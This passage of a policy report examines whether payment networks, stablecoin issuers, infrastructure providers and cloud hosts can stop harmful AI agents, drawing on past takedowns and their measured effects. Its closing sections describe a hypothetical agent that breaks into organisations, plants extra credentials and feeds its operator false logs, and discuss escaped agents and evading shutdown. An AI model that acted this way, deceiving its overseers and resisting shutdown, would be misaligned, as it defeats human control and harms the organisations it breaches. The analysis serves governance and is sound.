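- If the agent bought the wrong thing, the merchant loses unless it can show that the order matched its listing and the user's instructions.
- American Express has promised to cover cardholders for the mistakes of registered agents, but has not said what happens to merchants.

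The network rules do not make the agent platform pay in any of these cases. Unlike a stockbroker under the market access rule, the platform has little of its own money at risk, although a user could still sue it for breach of contract.

The networks also count disputes against the merchant. In much of the world, Visa's monitoring programme applies to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month, if these reach 1.5% of their online card sales. Gmail has a similar threshold for spam complaints, but counts them against the sender. If Visa also counted disputes against each agent provider and expelled the worst, it would put pressure on the companies best able to prevent mistakes.

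### What is running and what is planned

By late 2026 most of these parts existed, but few people used them without supervision. Fourez and Haymond said in September 2025 that Citi and US Bank cardholders could already use Agent Pay, and that all US Mastercard holders would be able to by mid-November. Mastercard and Santander completed a live agent payment in Europe in March 2026, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents had made real purchases with cards from more than 30 European issuers at merchants including lastminute.com, but it did not say how many.

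The largest consumer launch so far is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and opened on 13 November 2026. Chargeflow reports that the wallet serves only US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan who have eligible cards. The user approves each purchase with a check such as Face ID, and must approve it again if an important detail changes. That is a strong safeguard, but it means the limits meant for unsupervised agents have had little testing.

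Other pieces are less developed. In April, Visa began piloting Intelligent Commerce Connect, a single connection to several agent payment systems. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. The fine-grained permissions in Mastercard's restaurant example are still mostly a goal.

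Agents account for a small share of global e-commerce, about 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of transaction value, according to Mastercard's May report. The report also cites a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries in which only 9% were open to letting an AI buy things by itself.

All of these controls depend on registration. If an agent types its user's ordinary card number into a checkout page, the payment looks to the network like any other online sale. The issuer can still cap or freeze the card, but it will be responding to a suspicious payment and may never learn that an agent made it.

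### Paying in stablecoins

An agent can also avoid cards by paying in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar each. Stablecoins move between addresses on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and anyone can create an address without giving a name. Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC are the two largest.

The x402 protocol, which lets websites charge agents for each request, usually uses such tokens. The agent's software signs an authorisation that states the amount, the recipient and an expiry time. The seller typically passes it to a facilitator, a company that checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain. Once the payment settles, the seller delivers the page or data. No bank approves the transaction, and FBT Gibbons notes that neither the buyer nor the seller has a right to reverse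 it.

Some companies can still intervene. A facilitator can refuse to handle payments from a suspicious address, but a seller can use another facilitator or submit the payment itself. An exchange can refuse to turn the tokens into ordinary money. The issuer has the most direct control, because its token's software includes a blacklist. Once Circle blacklists an address, it can no longer send or receive USDC, so x402 payments from it fail. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements, for example to return money to a victim.

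Tether uses this power far more than Circle does. From 2023 to 2025, Tether froze about $3.3 billion at 7,268 addresses, while Circle froze $109 million at 372, according to AMLBot, a firm that traces cryptocurrency. Tether put its total at about $4.2 billion in February 2026. Tether often acts on police requests, whereas Circle says it waits for a court order or another legal requirement. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in July 2025, requires issuers licensed under it to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens.

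For comparison, the analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that criminal and sanctioned addresses received at least $154 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, 84% of it in stablecoins. The figures suggest that issuers freeze only a small part of the money, but they don't give a freeze rate, because a dollar that passes through several criminal addresses is counted each time.

Timing is a large part of the problem, because an issuer has to learn of a theft and decide to act, while a thief's software can move the money in seconds. Tether used to give targets warning by proposing each freeze publicly on the blockchain before confirming it. AMLBot calculated in 2025 that owners had moved $78 million out of targeted addresses between those two steps. A thief can also swap stablecoins for bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer to freeze them.

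A freeze is even less suited to controlling agents. It applies to an address, and an agent can create a new one for free. A freeze makes sense for a stolen $5 million, but nobody will obtain a court order over an agent that spends a tenth of a cent on each of a few thousand web pages.

Card and stablecoin payments are also becoming interchangeable. In March 2026, Visa published a way to use cards in the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe and Tempo created for payments between machines (Visa, 2026). Visa wants agents to support several payment networks. That is convenient for sellers, but an agent refused by one network could then switch to another in the middle of a task.

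### Following the money behind spam

The best evidence on payment cut-offs comes from research on spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues set out to find the services whose loss would hurt a spam business most. They collected almost a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010, visited the sites, and grouped them by affiliate programme, the business that supplied the goods and paid spammers a commission. They followed 45 programmes that sold pharmaceuticals, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

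The researchers traced the money by placing 120 orders with prepaid Visa cards. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 settled. The settlement records identified the acquirer, the bank that takes card payments for the seller. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods.

A seller who lost a web address could register a new one within minutes for a few dollars, but a new merchant account took days or weeks to set up, and few banks were willing to open one. The researchers suggested that the trade would lose most of its income if Western card issuers refused certain payments to those banks, though they had not yet seen this tried.

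*Priceless* (2012), by McCoy and colleagues, reported what happened when brand owners and card networks began to go after the sellers' merchant accounts. The researchers tracked which banks the sellers used over two years by continuing to buy from them. A test purchase revealed the acquirer, the brand owner complained to the card network, and the network pressed the acquirer, which could face a fine if it kept the merchant.

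Because of these complaints, sellers lost accounts, struggled to replace them and had to decline many of their customers' orders. One spammer wrote on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Sellers of pirated software, who faced the most persistent complaints, fared worst, and some programmes closed.

The sellers who survived moved to new banks, disguised what they were selling, and screened their orders for investigators posing as customers. Each step took time or lost them sales, but brand owners also had to keep making test purchases and filing complaints. The study had no comparison group, and other events, including police action and the closure of a large spam programme, hurt the trade in the same period. Still, the researchers could match particular complaints to particular accounts, which is stronger evidence than a fall in total spam would have been.

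These sellers were unusually vulnerable to payment cut-offs. They needed steady card payments from ordinary people, who were unlikely to use a more awkward payment method to buy pills. Victims of the trade were also willing to pay for the investigation. An agent that sells fake tickets to the public would be in a similar position.

### WikiLeaks

WikiLeaks began publishing US diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010. Within ten days, amid public pressure from US officials, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it. Bank of America followed later in December. The companies made these decisions themselves. No court had found that WikiLeaks broke the law, and the US Treasury said in January 2011 that it did not have grounds to put it on its sanctions list. By contrast, officials of the International Criminal Court later lost payment services because of formal US sanctions.

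WikiLeaks said the blockade destroyed 95% of its revenue. By its account, monthly donations fell from more than €100,000 in 2010 to between €6,000 and €7,000 in 2011. In October 2011 it said it would suspend publishing to concentrate on raising money, but it released new material that December and a large collection of company emails the following February.

WikiLeaks found other ways to receive donations. It began accepting bitcoin in June 2011, and sympathetic organisations in France and the United States later collected card donations for it. The Icelandic firm that processed its payments sued Visa's local partner, Valitor, for breach of contract, and in April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor to reopen the account or pay a daily fine. By then the blockade had lasted more than two years and had severely cut WikiLeaks' income, but it had not stopped the organisation's work for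 long, because publishing a document does not require a payment.

### Pornhub

On 4 December 2020 a *New York Times* column described videos of child sexual abuse and rape on Pornhub, a site that let anyone upload content. Mastercard and Visa said they would investigate. On 8 December Pornhub restricted uploads to verified users. On 10 December Mastercard barred the use of its cards on the site, saying it had confirmed that the site carried unlawful content, and Visa suspended payments while it continued to investigate. A few days later Pornhub removed every video uploaded by unverified users, cutting its library from more than 13 million videos to about 3 million.

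This was a much larger change in conduct than the WikiLeaks blockade produced. Pornhub's owner had a large lawful business to protect, including other sites that took cards, and the networks were objecting to something it could fix. The column also brought pressure from the public and legislators, so the networks weren't the only cause of the change.

The site stayed open. It earned most of its money from advertising, which the cut-off did not affect, and it kept selling subscriptions through bank transfers and cryptocurrency. Performers who sold videos there lost card sales, though they had done nothing wrong, and many came to rely more on other platforms. In August 2022, after a judge refused to dismiss a victim's lawsuit against Visa, Visa and Mastercard also suspended payments for advertising through the site owner's ad business. Nobody has measured how many of the unlawful videos reappeared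 elsewhere.

### Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving the game stores Steam and itch.io over games that depicted rape, incest and child abuse. Steam, the largest store for PC games, soon banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many adult games. Itch.io, a much smaller store popular with independent developers, hid all its adult works from search while it reviewed them. Press reports counted more than 20,000 hidden items.

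It was hard to find anyone who admitted making the decision. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had declined to speak to it directly and had dealt with the processors and their banks instead. According to Valve, the processors then cited a Mastercard rule against payments that could damage its brand. Both accounts can be true, because a network can write a vague rule backed by fines, and each company below it then has a reason to interpret the rule more strictly than the network might have.

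The stores complied within days or weeks, because losing card payments would have cost them the sales of all their other games. At the end of July itch.io began to restore free adult games, but not paid ones. Some developers gave their work away or sent buyers to specialist adult stores. The pressure from payment companies moved games to other sites or stopped them from earning money more than it removed them from the internet, and it affected lawful games as well as those in the complaint.

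A large AI platform would be in Steam's position. If a card network threatened to expel it over one kind of agent, the platform would probably withdraw that kind quickly, and perhaps others that the network had not mentioned. The threat would not affect an operator that takes no card payments.

### Which harms depend on payment

Payment companies have the most control when the payment itself does the harm, such as when an agent buys the wrong ticket or tests stolen card numbers. The card issuer sees the charge as it happens and can decline it, and often has its own money at risk.

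They also have a good chance of stopping agents that sell something worthless or illegal to the public by card. As with the spam pharmacies, an investigator can make a test purchase to identify the seller's bank. Some scams instead persuade people to pay by bank transfer, gift card or cryptocurrency, and those payments don't go through the card networks.

Ticket scalpers need a card for every order, but the payments are genuine, so the card issuer has no reason to block them. The box office is better placed to intervene because it can limit how many tickets each card buys.

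Many of the most serious harms need no payment when they occur. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to buy anything from it. An agent can also guess passwords, copy private files, harass someone or flood a forum with false stories without paying for anything. Its operator may have paid for a server or a model subscription beforehand, but that charge looks like any other customer's, and an operator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware avoids even that. A thief who wants to profit from stolen files needs payment only after taking them, usually in cryptocurrency.

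## How well has cutting off sites and services at the infrastructure level worked?

An agent that never pays anyone still needs a computer, a network connection and sometimes a web address, and the companies that provide these can often withdraw them. Companies have cut off spammers, hate forums and attack services this way for almost twenty years. In a few cases, researchers have measured how much activity stopped and for how long.

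### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members harass individuals, many of them transgender, disabled or autistic. In August 2022 a member falsely told police that a transgender activist in Canada had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She started a Twitter campaign to get technology companies to drop the forum. The campaign's main target was Cloudflare, which protected Kiwi Farms from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a site with traffic until it stops responding.

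Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, followed what happened next:

- On 3 September Cloudflare withdrew its protection.
- On 5 September DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor that the forum had switched to, did the same.
- On 15 September a third protection company, DiamWall, dropped the forum, which also lost its .top web address.
- From 23 October several of the large networks that connect internet providers to each other, including Zayo and Lumen, intermittently refused to carry its traffic.

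The forum was completely offline from 19 to 26 September and again from 23 to 29 October, but it came back both times.

The researchers collected the forum's public posts, about 10 million since 2013, along with messages from its Telegram channels and estimates of its web traffic. They compared the two months before Cloudflare's decision with the four months after. Cloudflare's withdrawal alone cut posting by only about 20%, and the publicity briefly doubled the number of visits. Members talked on Telegram while the forum was down and returned when it came back online. By the end of the year, posts, active users and traffic were all down by about half.

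The losses were mostly casual members, of whom about 87% left, while half of the most active members stayed. Almost 1,500 newcomers also joined. An automated tool rated their posts as much more toxic than everyone else's in the first two weeks, but the toxicity later fell to the same level. Posting on the forum's main rival, Lolcow Farm, did not change significantly, so a general decline in this kind of forum probably doesn't explain the drop.

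The drop may not have lasted. Vu and colleagues say that Kiwi Farms recovered quickly from further attacks after their study period and eventually regained its earlier level of activity. Between May and July 2023, it then moved mainly to the dark web, which requires special software to reach. The researchers had no data on harassment away from the forum, so they could not tell whether its victims were safer.

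Kiwi Farms survived largely because of its owner. He had his own copy of everything on the forum, so no supplier could delete it. When DDoS protection companies stopped serving the site, he built his own defences, and he founded a hosting company to run it. The campaigners were less persistent. They posted almost 900 tweets on their busiest day in August, but fewer than 100 a day within a few weeks and almost none soon after that.

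The forum had also survived earlier cut-offs. Mastercard, Visa and PayPal dropped it in 2016, and hundreds of hosting companies turned it away between 2014 and 2019, but this did not reduce its overall activity.

### DDoS-for-hire services

Websites known as booters let customers with little technical skill launch DDoS attacks for a few dollars a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt an exam at school.

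On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters it could reach, about half of those then operating. US prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old operator. In May 2023 the police seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which they had seized before. Companies such as Cloudflare and the domain registrar Namecheap helped by redirecting visitors to a police notice.

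Vu, Kristoff and colleagues measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). Some of them had worked with the police on the operation, and they hosted the notice that visitors saw, which let them count visits directly. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 23 never returned and 25 came back under new addresses, half of those within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May came back, half within 42 hours.

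The returning sites had trouble regaining their customers, and traffic to their new addresses was 80 to 90% lower than to the old ones. Attacks did not fall by a similar amount, which suggests that most customers had not given up.

The researchers measured attacks with two networks of decoy machines that attackers try to use, a security company's records, and the booters' own published totals. For each source, they compared weekly attacks with the number expected from earlier trends and the time of year. The December seizures cut attacks by 20 to 40%, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. The May seizures made no clear difference.

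Even the December figure may overstate the effect. The number of attacks often drops around Christmas, and two of the four sources also showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown. The researchers therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit.

Attacks recovered because the seizures left much of the market intact. Two booters that together claimed more than half of all attacks survived both rounds, and new ones opened to replace those that had closed. An earlier operation, the FBI's seizure of 15 booters in December 2018, also reduced attack traffic only temporarily, according to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019). The paper used data from two internet providers and a large exchange where networks swap traffic.

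### McColo

In November 2008 two companies had a larger effect, without any police involvement, by disconnecting McColo, a hosting company in California. McColo hosted the servers that controlled several large botnets, which are groups of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and can give orders to, in this case to send spam. The two companies were McColo's main connections to the internet, and they cut it off after the journalist Brian Krebs brought them evidence he had collected over months. Spam fell almost at once, according to Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008).

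Estimates of the fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, measured a drop of about 60% in attempts to deliver spam. It said the lowest estimates probably came from people who counted messages after a filter had removed most of the spam.

In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton examined the email arriving at a medium-sized British internet provider. He confirmed the drop in spam, but found that it was disproportionately in spam that some simple detection methods already caught. People whose providers used those methods may therefore have noticed less improvement than the totals suggest.

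Disconnecting McColo probably did reduce spam. When it briefly got back online through another network, Telia, Spamhaus saw McColo's botnets start sending spam again. Telia cut the connection within hours.

If computers in Srizbi, the largest of these botnets, lost contact with their controllers, they would try a changing list of web addresses that their software calculated from the date. Researchers at the security company FireEye worked out the list and registered the addresses first. But they had to keep buying new ones, and after about two weeks they stopped because of the cost. Srizbi's operators then registered the next addresses and regained control of the botnet.

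By April 2009 spam again made up 94% of all email, roughly the same share as before the McColo shutdown, according to *Spam levels back to 94 percent of all e-mail* (De Maesschalck, 2009), which cites the *New York Times*. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that spam had returned to its old volume. One phone call to each of two companies might have prevented more spam than years of filtering had, but only for a few months. Spammers also learned from the shutdown and, according to De Maesschalck, began building botnets whose computers pass orders to one another, which have no central controller for a host to disconnect.

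### The Daily Stormer, 8chan and Parler

Three well-known American cases are less well measured, but they show how much depends on the service that a site loses.

The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, mocked a woman killed during the August 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Within days GoDaddy and then Google refused to handle its web address, and Cloudflare stopped protecting it. The site moved to the dark web and tried a series of new addresses, losing several of them. It found a new protection company and was soon back on the ordinary web. Two years later Cloudflare wrote that the site was still available and that it boasted of having more readers than ever.

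Cloudflare wrote this while announcing that it would drop 8chan, a message board where the man accused of killing people at a Walmart in El Paso in August 2019 had apparently posted a manifesto. 8chan switched to the company that had taken on the Daily Stormer. But Voxility, which rented that company its equipment, cut the company off within a day, which also knocked the Daily Stormer offline. 8chan came back as 8kun in November. Its owner had told Congress that he was keeping the board offline voluntarily while he improved its moderation, so the three-month gap does not show how long it needed to find new suppliers.

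Parler was a much larger target, a social network with millions of users that was popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Google and Apple removed its app from their stores, and Amazon Web Services stopped hosting it late on 10 January. Parler put up a holding page within a week, but its network did not return until 15 February.

Parler lost the computers it ran on, while the other two sites mainly lost web addresses and protection. A site that loses its address still has its software and data and can register another address in minutes. Parler had to find a company with enough computers to serve millions of people, move its data there and get it all working again. Its chief executive said that Parler had avoided building on Amazon's proprietary tools, which should have made it easier to move. He first expected the site to be offline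 for up to a week. But large hosting companies turned Parler down, and other suppliers left at the same time, including Twilio, which it used to verify phone numbers.

Parler users' overall use of fringe social media did not fall while the site was offline. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used records of what large panels of Americans did online to compare Parler's active users with similar people who did not use it. During the outage, Parler's users became more likely to visit alternatives such as Gab and Rumble on a given day, by about 11 percentage points on computers and 16 on phones.

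### Residential proxy networks

The most recent evidence concerns residential proxy networks, which could help AI agents avoid many of the controls described so far. These networks send their customers' traffic through other people's home internet connections. A scraper with access to a million homes can send a few requests from each and stay under a website's limit on requests per address. Lumen's *Symbiotic parasites: the modern proxy ecosystem* says that some AI companies use these networks to collect training data despite websites' rules. Lumen, which runs one of the internet's largest networks, tracks more than 30 botnets that supply such proxies, with almost 20 million addresses a day between them.

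Some people agree to share their connection for money, but many don't know they're sharing it. The proxy software may be hidden in an app or preinstalled on a cheap TV box.

In January 2026 Google moved against IPIDEA, which it described as one of the largest of these proxy networks. SecurityWeek's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Proxy Network* reports that Google took legal action against the web addresses IPIDEA used and shared technical details of its software with others. According to Lumen, IPIDEA was working again within hours, but with about a third less traffic and a quarter fewer infected devices. These losses lasted for months, but by early July IPIDEA was larger than it had been before Google acted.

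On 2 July the FBI seized hundreds of web addresses belonging to another large network, NetNut, as Krebs (2026) reports in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*. Security companies had linked NetNut to a botnet of at least two million devices. Google disabled the accounts NetNut used to control the devices. It also made Android phones warn their owners about apps containing NetNut's software and disable those apps.

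NetNut collapsed as a service. Layer3 Intel, which monitors proxy networks by sending requests through them, reports in *Measuring the NetNut takedown* that it was seeing about 1.2 million NetNut addresses an hour before the takedown. Over roughly the next 60 hours, that number fell by more than 99%, and it did not recover in the following days.

Layer3 Intel then found that 79% of the addresses it had seen on NetNut in the two days before the shutdown appeared on a competing network within two weeks. Because home addresses come and go, the company repeated the comparison for early June, when nothing had happened to NetNut, and got 86%. The takedown therefore accounts for a difference of about seven percentage points. The company estimated that the takedown removed about 1.06 million of the 33 million addresses NetNut had used in its final month, or 3%.

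The June comparison makes this one of the better-designed measurements of a takedown, but it covers only one ordinary month and counts addresses instead of devices. Two infected devices in the same home can share an address, and one device can have several addresses in a month. Google said NetNut had lost millions of devices because of the operation. This is compatible with Layer3 Intel's result, because someone else could still be using the devices that NetNut lost.

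Many devices work for several proxy networks at once, either because they carry more than one company's software or because the networks resell each other's connections. iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* cites figures from the data company IPinfo showing that 46% of proxy addresses appear in more than one provider's pool. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) acknowledges that an operator that loses its own devices starts buying capacity from competitors, as Google saw after the action against IPIDEA.

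Lumen reports that Dutch police destroyed the botnet behind a service called ASOCKS, and that nobody had rebuilt it when Lumen wrote. But ASOCKS had hardly any downtime because it sent its customers' traffic through other networks.

In November 2026 Google tried to stop the supply of new devices to proxy networks. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reports that Google cut its ties with Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer that it accused of putting malicious software on TV boxes. Google also took down the servers that controlled the software and closed the gap that had let Videostrong install it when a customer first switched on a box. Many proxy networks had got devices through Videostrong. Google expects the operation to cut off at least 10 million devices in addition to the 1.3 million TV boxes in the botnet, but it is too early to check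 this.

### Why some targets recovered faster

The results in these cases depended partly on how many substitute providers the target had, how fast it could move to another one, whether several companies acted together, and whether anyone arrested the operators.

| Target | Substitute providers | Time until it was back | Joint action | Arrests or charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Few for DDoS protection | About a week, twice | Many companies, one after another | None |
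| Booters, December 2022 | Many | About a day, for the half that returned | Police and registrars on one day | Some operators |
| McColo's botnets, 2008 | Many hosts | About two weeks for Srizbi | Both of McColo's main connections | None at the time |
| Parler, 2021 | Few willing hosts of sufficient size | Five weeks | App stores and host within three days | None |
| IPIDEA, January 2026 | Many rival networks to buy from | Hours | Google and partners, against one network | None announced |

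How well a cutoff works seems to depend mostly on how many substitutes are available. Booters needed only a new web address, which many companies sell. Kiwi Farms needed protection from DDoS attacks, which few companies could provide and even fewer would offer to the forum. Even when substitutes are scarce, a target may be able to build its own, as the forum's owner eventually did.

How quickly a target comes back online depends on how much it has to move and how well it has prepared. Some booter operators kept spare addresses ready. The nine booters that police seized twice typically had a working site within an hour of registering a new address in the second round. A small agent program that calls a model over the internet could probably move as easily as a booter. An operator who needs a rack of specialised chips to run a large open-weight model would find it harder to move, as Parler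 did.

Joint action works by removing substitutes, so its timing matters. Companies dropped Kiwi Farms over several weeks, which gave its owner time to find a replacement after each loss. The forum went offline only when he ran out of replacements. The actions against proxy networks involved several partners but usually targeted one network at a time, so other networks could still supply the targeted one. Lumen concludes that taking down one network or its botnet alone is likely to bring only brief relief.

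Arrests can remove the person who would otherwise rebuild a site. Vu and colleagues argue that cutting off a forum is unlikely to be very effective unless someone arrests or otherwise deters the people who maintain it. They contrast Kiwi Farms with Silk Road, an online drug market that closed for good after the FBI arrested its founder in 2013. But Silk Road's customers moved to several smaller markets, so the trade continued. An arrest probably works better against a community that relies on one capable person than against a business that many people know how to run.

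These comparisons are rough because there are only a few cases, they differ in many other ways, and they weren't chosen at random. The crackdown on booters also combined arrests, seizures and fake booter sites run by British police, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

### Does displacement make takedowns pointless?

In almost all of these cases, the blocked activity moved to another provider, method or country, which is called displacement. A takedown can also suppress an activity for a while, shrink it permanently or make it more expensive, and at least one of these effects is still possible when displacement occurs.

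The evidence is strongest that cutting off sites and services suppresses abuse temporarily. The seizures reduced DDoS attacks for only six weeks, but police timed them for the Christmas holidays, when attacks on games are usually most common. Disconnecting McColo spared people a great deal of spam over several months, at almost no public expense. A short interruption is also enough when the harm depends on timing. If a host stops a runaway agent mid-attack, the victim may have time to fix the weakness, even if the operator restarts the agent the next day.

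The evidence for lasting reductions in activity is weaker. Kiwi Farms lost half of its activity for at least four months, and 23 booters closed for good. But the number of DDoS attacks recovered without those booters, so judging a takedown only by what happened to its target is a mistake. Similarly, NetNut's service disappeared, but most of its addresses stayed on the market.

One clearer success came from fixing the weakness criminals were using. Kimwolf, a botnet that launched record-breaking DDoS attacks, had spread to millions of TV boxes through a security hole in residential proxy services. According to Krebs, dozens of these services closed the hole after researchers published it in January 2026. This helped break Kimwolf into much smaller botnets, whose attacks network operators could handle more easily.

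Reducing demand also avoids displacement, at least for a time. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police paid for search advertisements warning people searching for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on other countries kept rising. Vu and colleagues report that the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but the effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped.

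Takedowns also hurt operators who survive them. Booter operators had to buy new addresses, rebuild their sites and compensate their customers for the lost time. Some decided this was no longer worth it, and one tried to sell his source code. The owner of Kiwi Farms had to become his own hosting company. Vu and colleagues argue that even if such pressure never ends the trade, it would succeed by turning DDoS attacks from something any teenager can buy into something only skilled people can do.

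However, operators who rebuild after being cut off can become harder to stop. After McColo was cut off, spammers built botnets without a central controller. The share of seized booter addresses registered with American companies fell from 88% in the first round to 69% in the second. A month after Google's action against IPIDEA, a proxy network called G3Proxy moved its control servers from the United States to China. Cutting off a target therefore leaves a company or government less able to do so again, which is a reason to save the measure for serious cases and to coordinate it properly.

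AI may also make moving easier. On a server connected to NetNut, Lumen found settings for Anthropic's Claude and scripts suggesting that the operators were using AI models to write applications and manage their systems. The owner of Kiwi Farms spent weeks finding suppliers, moving servers and repairing software. An agent could do much of that work in less time, so future targets may return faster than past ones did.

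## Can cloud hosts shut an agent down?

A cloud host can switch off a rented machine in seconds, but that may not stop the agent running on it. The agent may also have copies on other machines, use a model that runs somewhere else, and have logins that still work after the machine is off.

### Five meanings of "shutdown"

Suppose a travel start-up's booking agent begins buying tickets that nobody ordered. The agent's program runs on a rented server, sends its requests to a model that a developer hosts, and holds tokens for customers' airline accounts. "Shutting it down" could mean any of five things:

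| Act | Who can do it | How fast it works | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the process | The start-up, or the cloud host | Seconds | The program's files, its credentials and any other copies |
| Suspend the cloud account | The cloud host | Minutes | Backups, and copies with other hosts |
| Cut the start-up's access to the model | The model's developer | At the agent's next request | The program, which can call another model |
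| Revoke credentials | Identity providers, banks and airlines | From at once to more than an hour | The program, the model and any credentials nobody knows about |
| Withdraw the model everywhere | The developer | Minutes to hours, where the developer runs the model itself | Copies of the model on other people's machines |

These times are approximate and exclude the days it can take to decide to act and to identify the program or account to act on.

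Stopping the process is the most precise measure, but many servers automatically restart a program that stops, so the start-up would have to turn that feature off too. Suspending the cloud account prevents a restart, but it also takes down the start-up's website and everything else it runs there. The model's developer could cut off the agent's access without affecting the website, but whoever controls the program could then connect it to another company's model.

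Withdrawing a model everywhere also affects people who have nothing to do with the problem. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred access only for foreign nationals, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls later that month, and access resumed.

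The idea of a kill switch comes from industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when they detect a hazard. A refinery has one site and one owner. In an AI incident, according to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), officials would need to work out where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. Blocking one address might stop a criminal misusing a commercial model, but if an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, officials may need several companies to carry out several broad measures at once.

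### Hosted and open-weight models

An agent that calls a hosted model depends on a company that can stop it wherever its program runs. If the start-up moved its program from Amazon's cloud to a server in the office basement, the model's developer could still refuse its requests. The start-up could get around this by opening an account under another name or switching to a competitor's model.

If the agent uses an open-weight model on rented machines, the model's developer can't switch it off. The cloud host can, but it has to find the right customer without inspecting what its customers' machines are doing. If the operator owns the machines, no cloud host is involved, so the authorities would have to find and seize the hardware or persuade an internet provider to disconnect it.

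Some agents fall between these cases. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on machines in a shared data centre. The developer's contract controls what the firm may sell, but gives the developer no way to stop the agent. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and creates extra credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. It also feeds the firm false logs. The data centre's operator could still switch off the machines. If the operator refused, the government would need a court order, which takes time.

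Cutting the electricity is not a dependable last resort either. Colgan and colleagues conclude that US officials could not do it both quickly and lawfully. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent could run in more places than could have trained its model, and those places are smaller and harder to spot.

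### The case for using cloud hosts as regulators

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed making what they call compute providers responsible for enforcing AI rules. The term includes cloud hosts and companies that run data centres for their own use. The proposal gives them four roles:

- As securers, they protect models and data from theft. A thief who copies a closed model can run it without the developer's permission, much like an open-weight model.
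- As record keepers, they keep information about who their customers are and how much computing they use, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether the work on their machines matches what customers have reported.
- As enforcers, they slow down or cut off customers who break the rules.

The argument starts from the fact that developers train and serve frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Few companies own that many, and each one typically serves several AI firms, so a regulator could reach most of the industry by supervising a handful of hosts. Governments already enforce rules through other businesses. They require banks to identify their customers and act against money laundering, and they require airlines to check passengers and sometimes refuse to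 let them board. Cloud hosts already collect much of the necessary information for billing.

Heim and colleagues say that, with current technology, a host can probably distinguish large-scale training from large-scale use of a finished model, and that it can estimate how much computing each job uses. But it can't tell which model a customer is running, or why, unless it looks at the customer's code or data. They therefore rate suspending an account as "highly feasible" but say that hosts can't yet cut off a particular model, or one that behaves like a computer worm.

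### Privacy, visibility and displacement

A host that looked closely enough to recognise a dangerous agent would also see other customers' trade secrets and medical records. Governments can seek even the basic records a host keeps. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. They propose monitoring only the few customers that use enough computing power for frontier AI, and relying mainly on billing and usage data. They also hope that a technique called confidential computing will eventually let customers prove facts about their work without revealing it. But because this technique stops a host from seeing a customer's work, it would make an agent harder to detect unless the host required the right proofs.

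Customers could also hide what they are doing by disguising a job, which would make it less efficient, or by splitting it among several hosts so that none sees the whole. Heim and colleagues reply that splitting is hard for the most advanced models. Each new generation has needed about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer training the next one would need more than ten hosts to keep each share under a threshold set just above today's models. They are more worried about developers that own their data centres or have close financial ties to a host, because both sides would gain from false reports. For those companies they suggest inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

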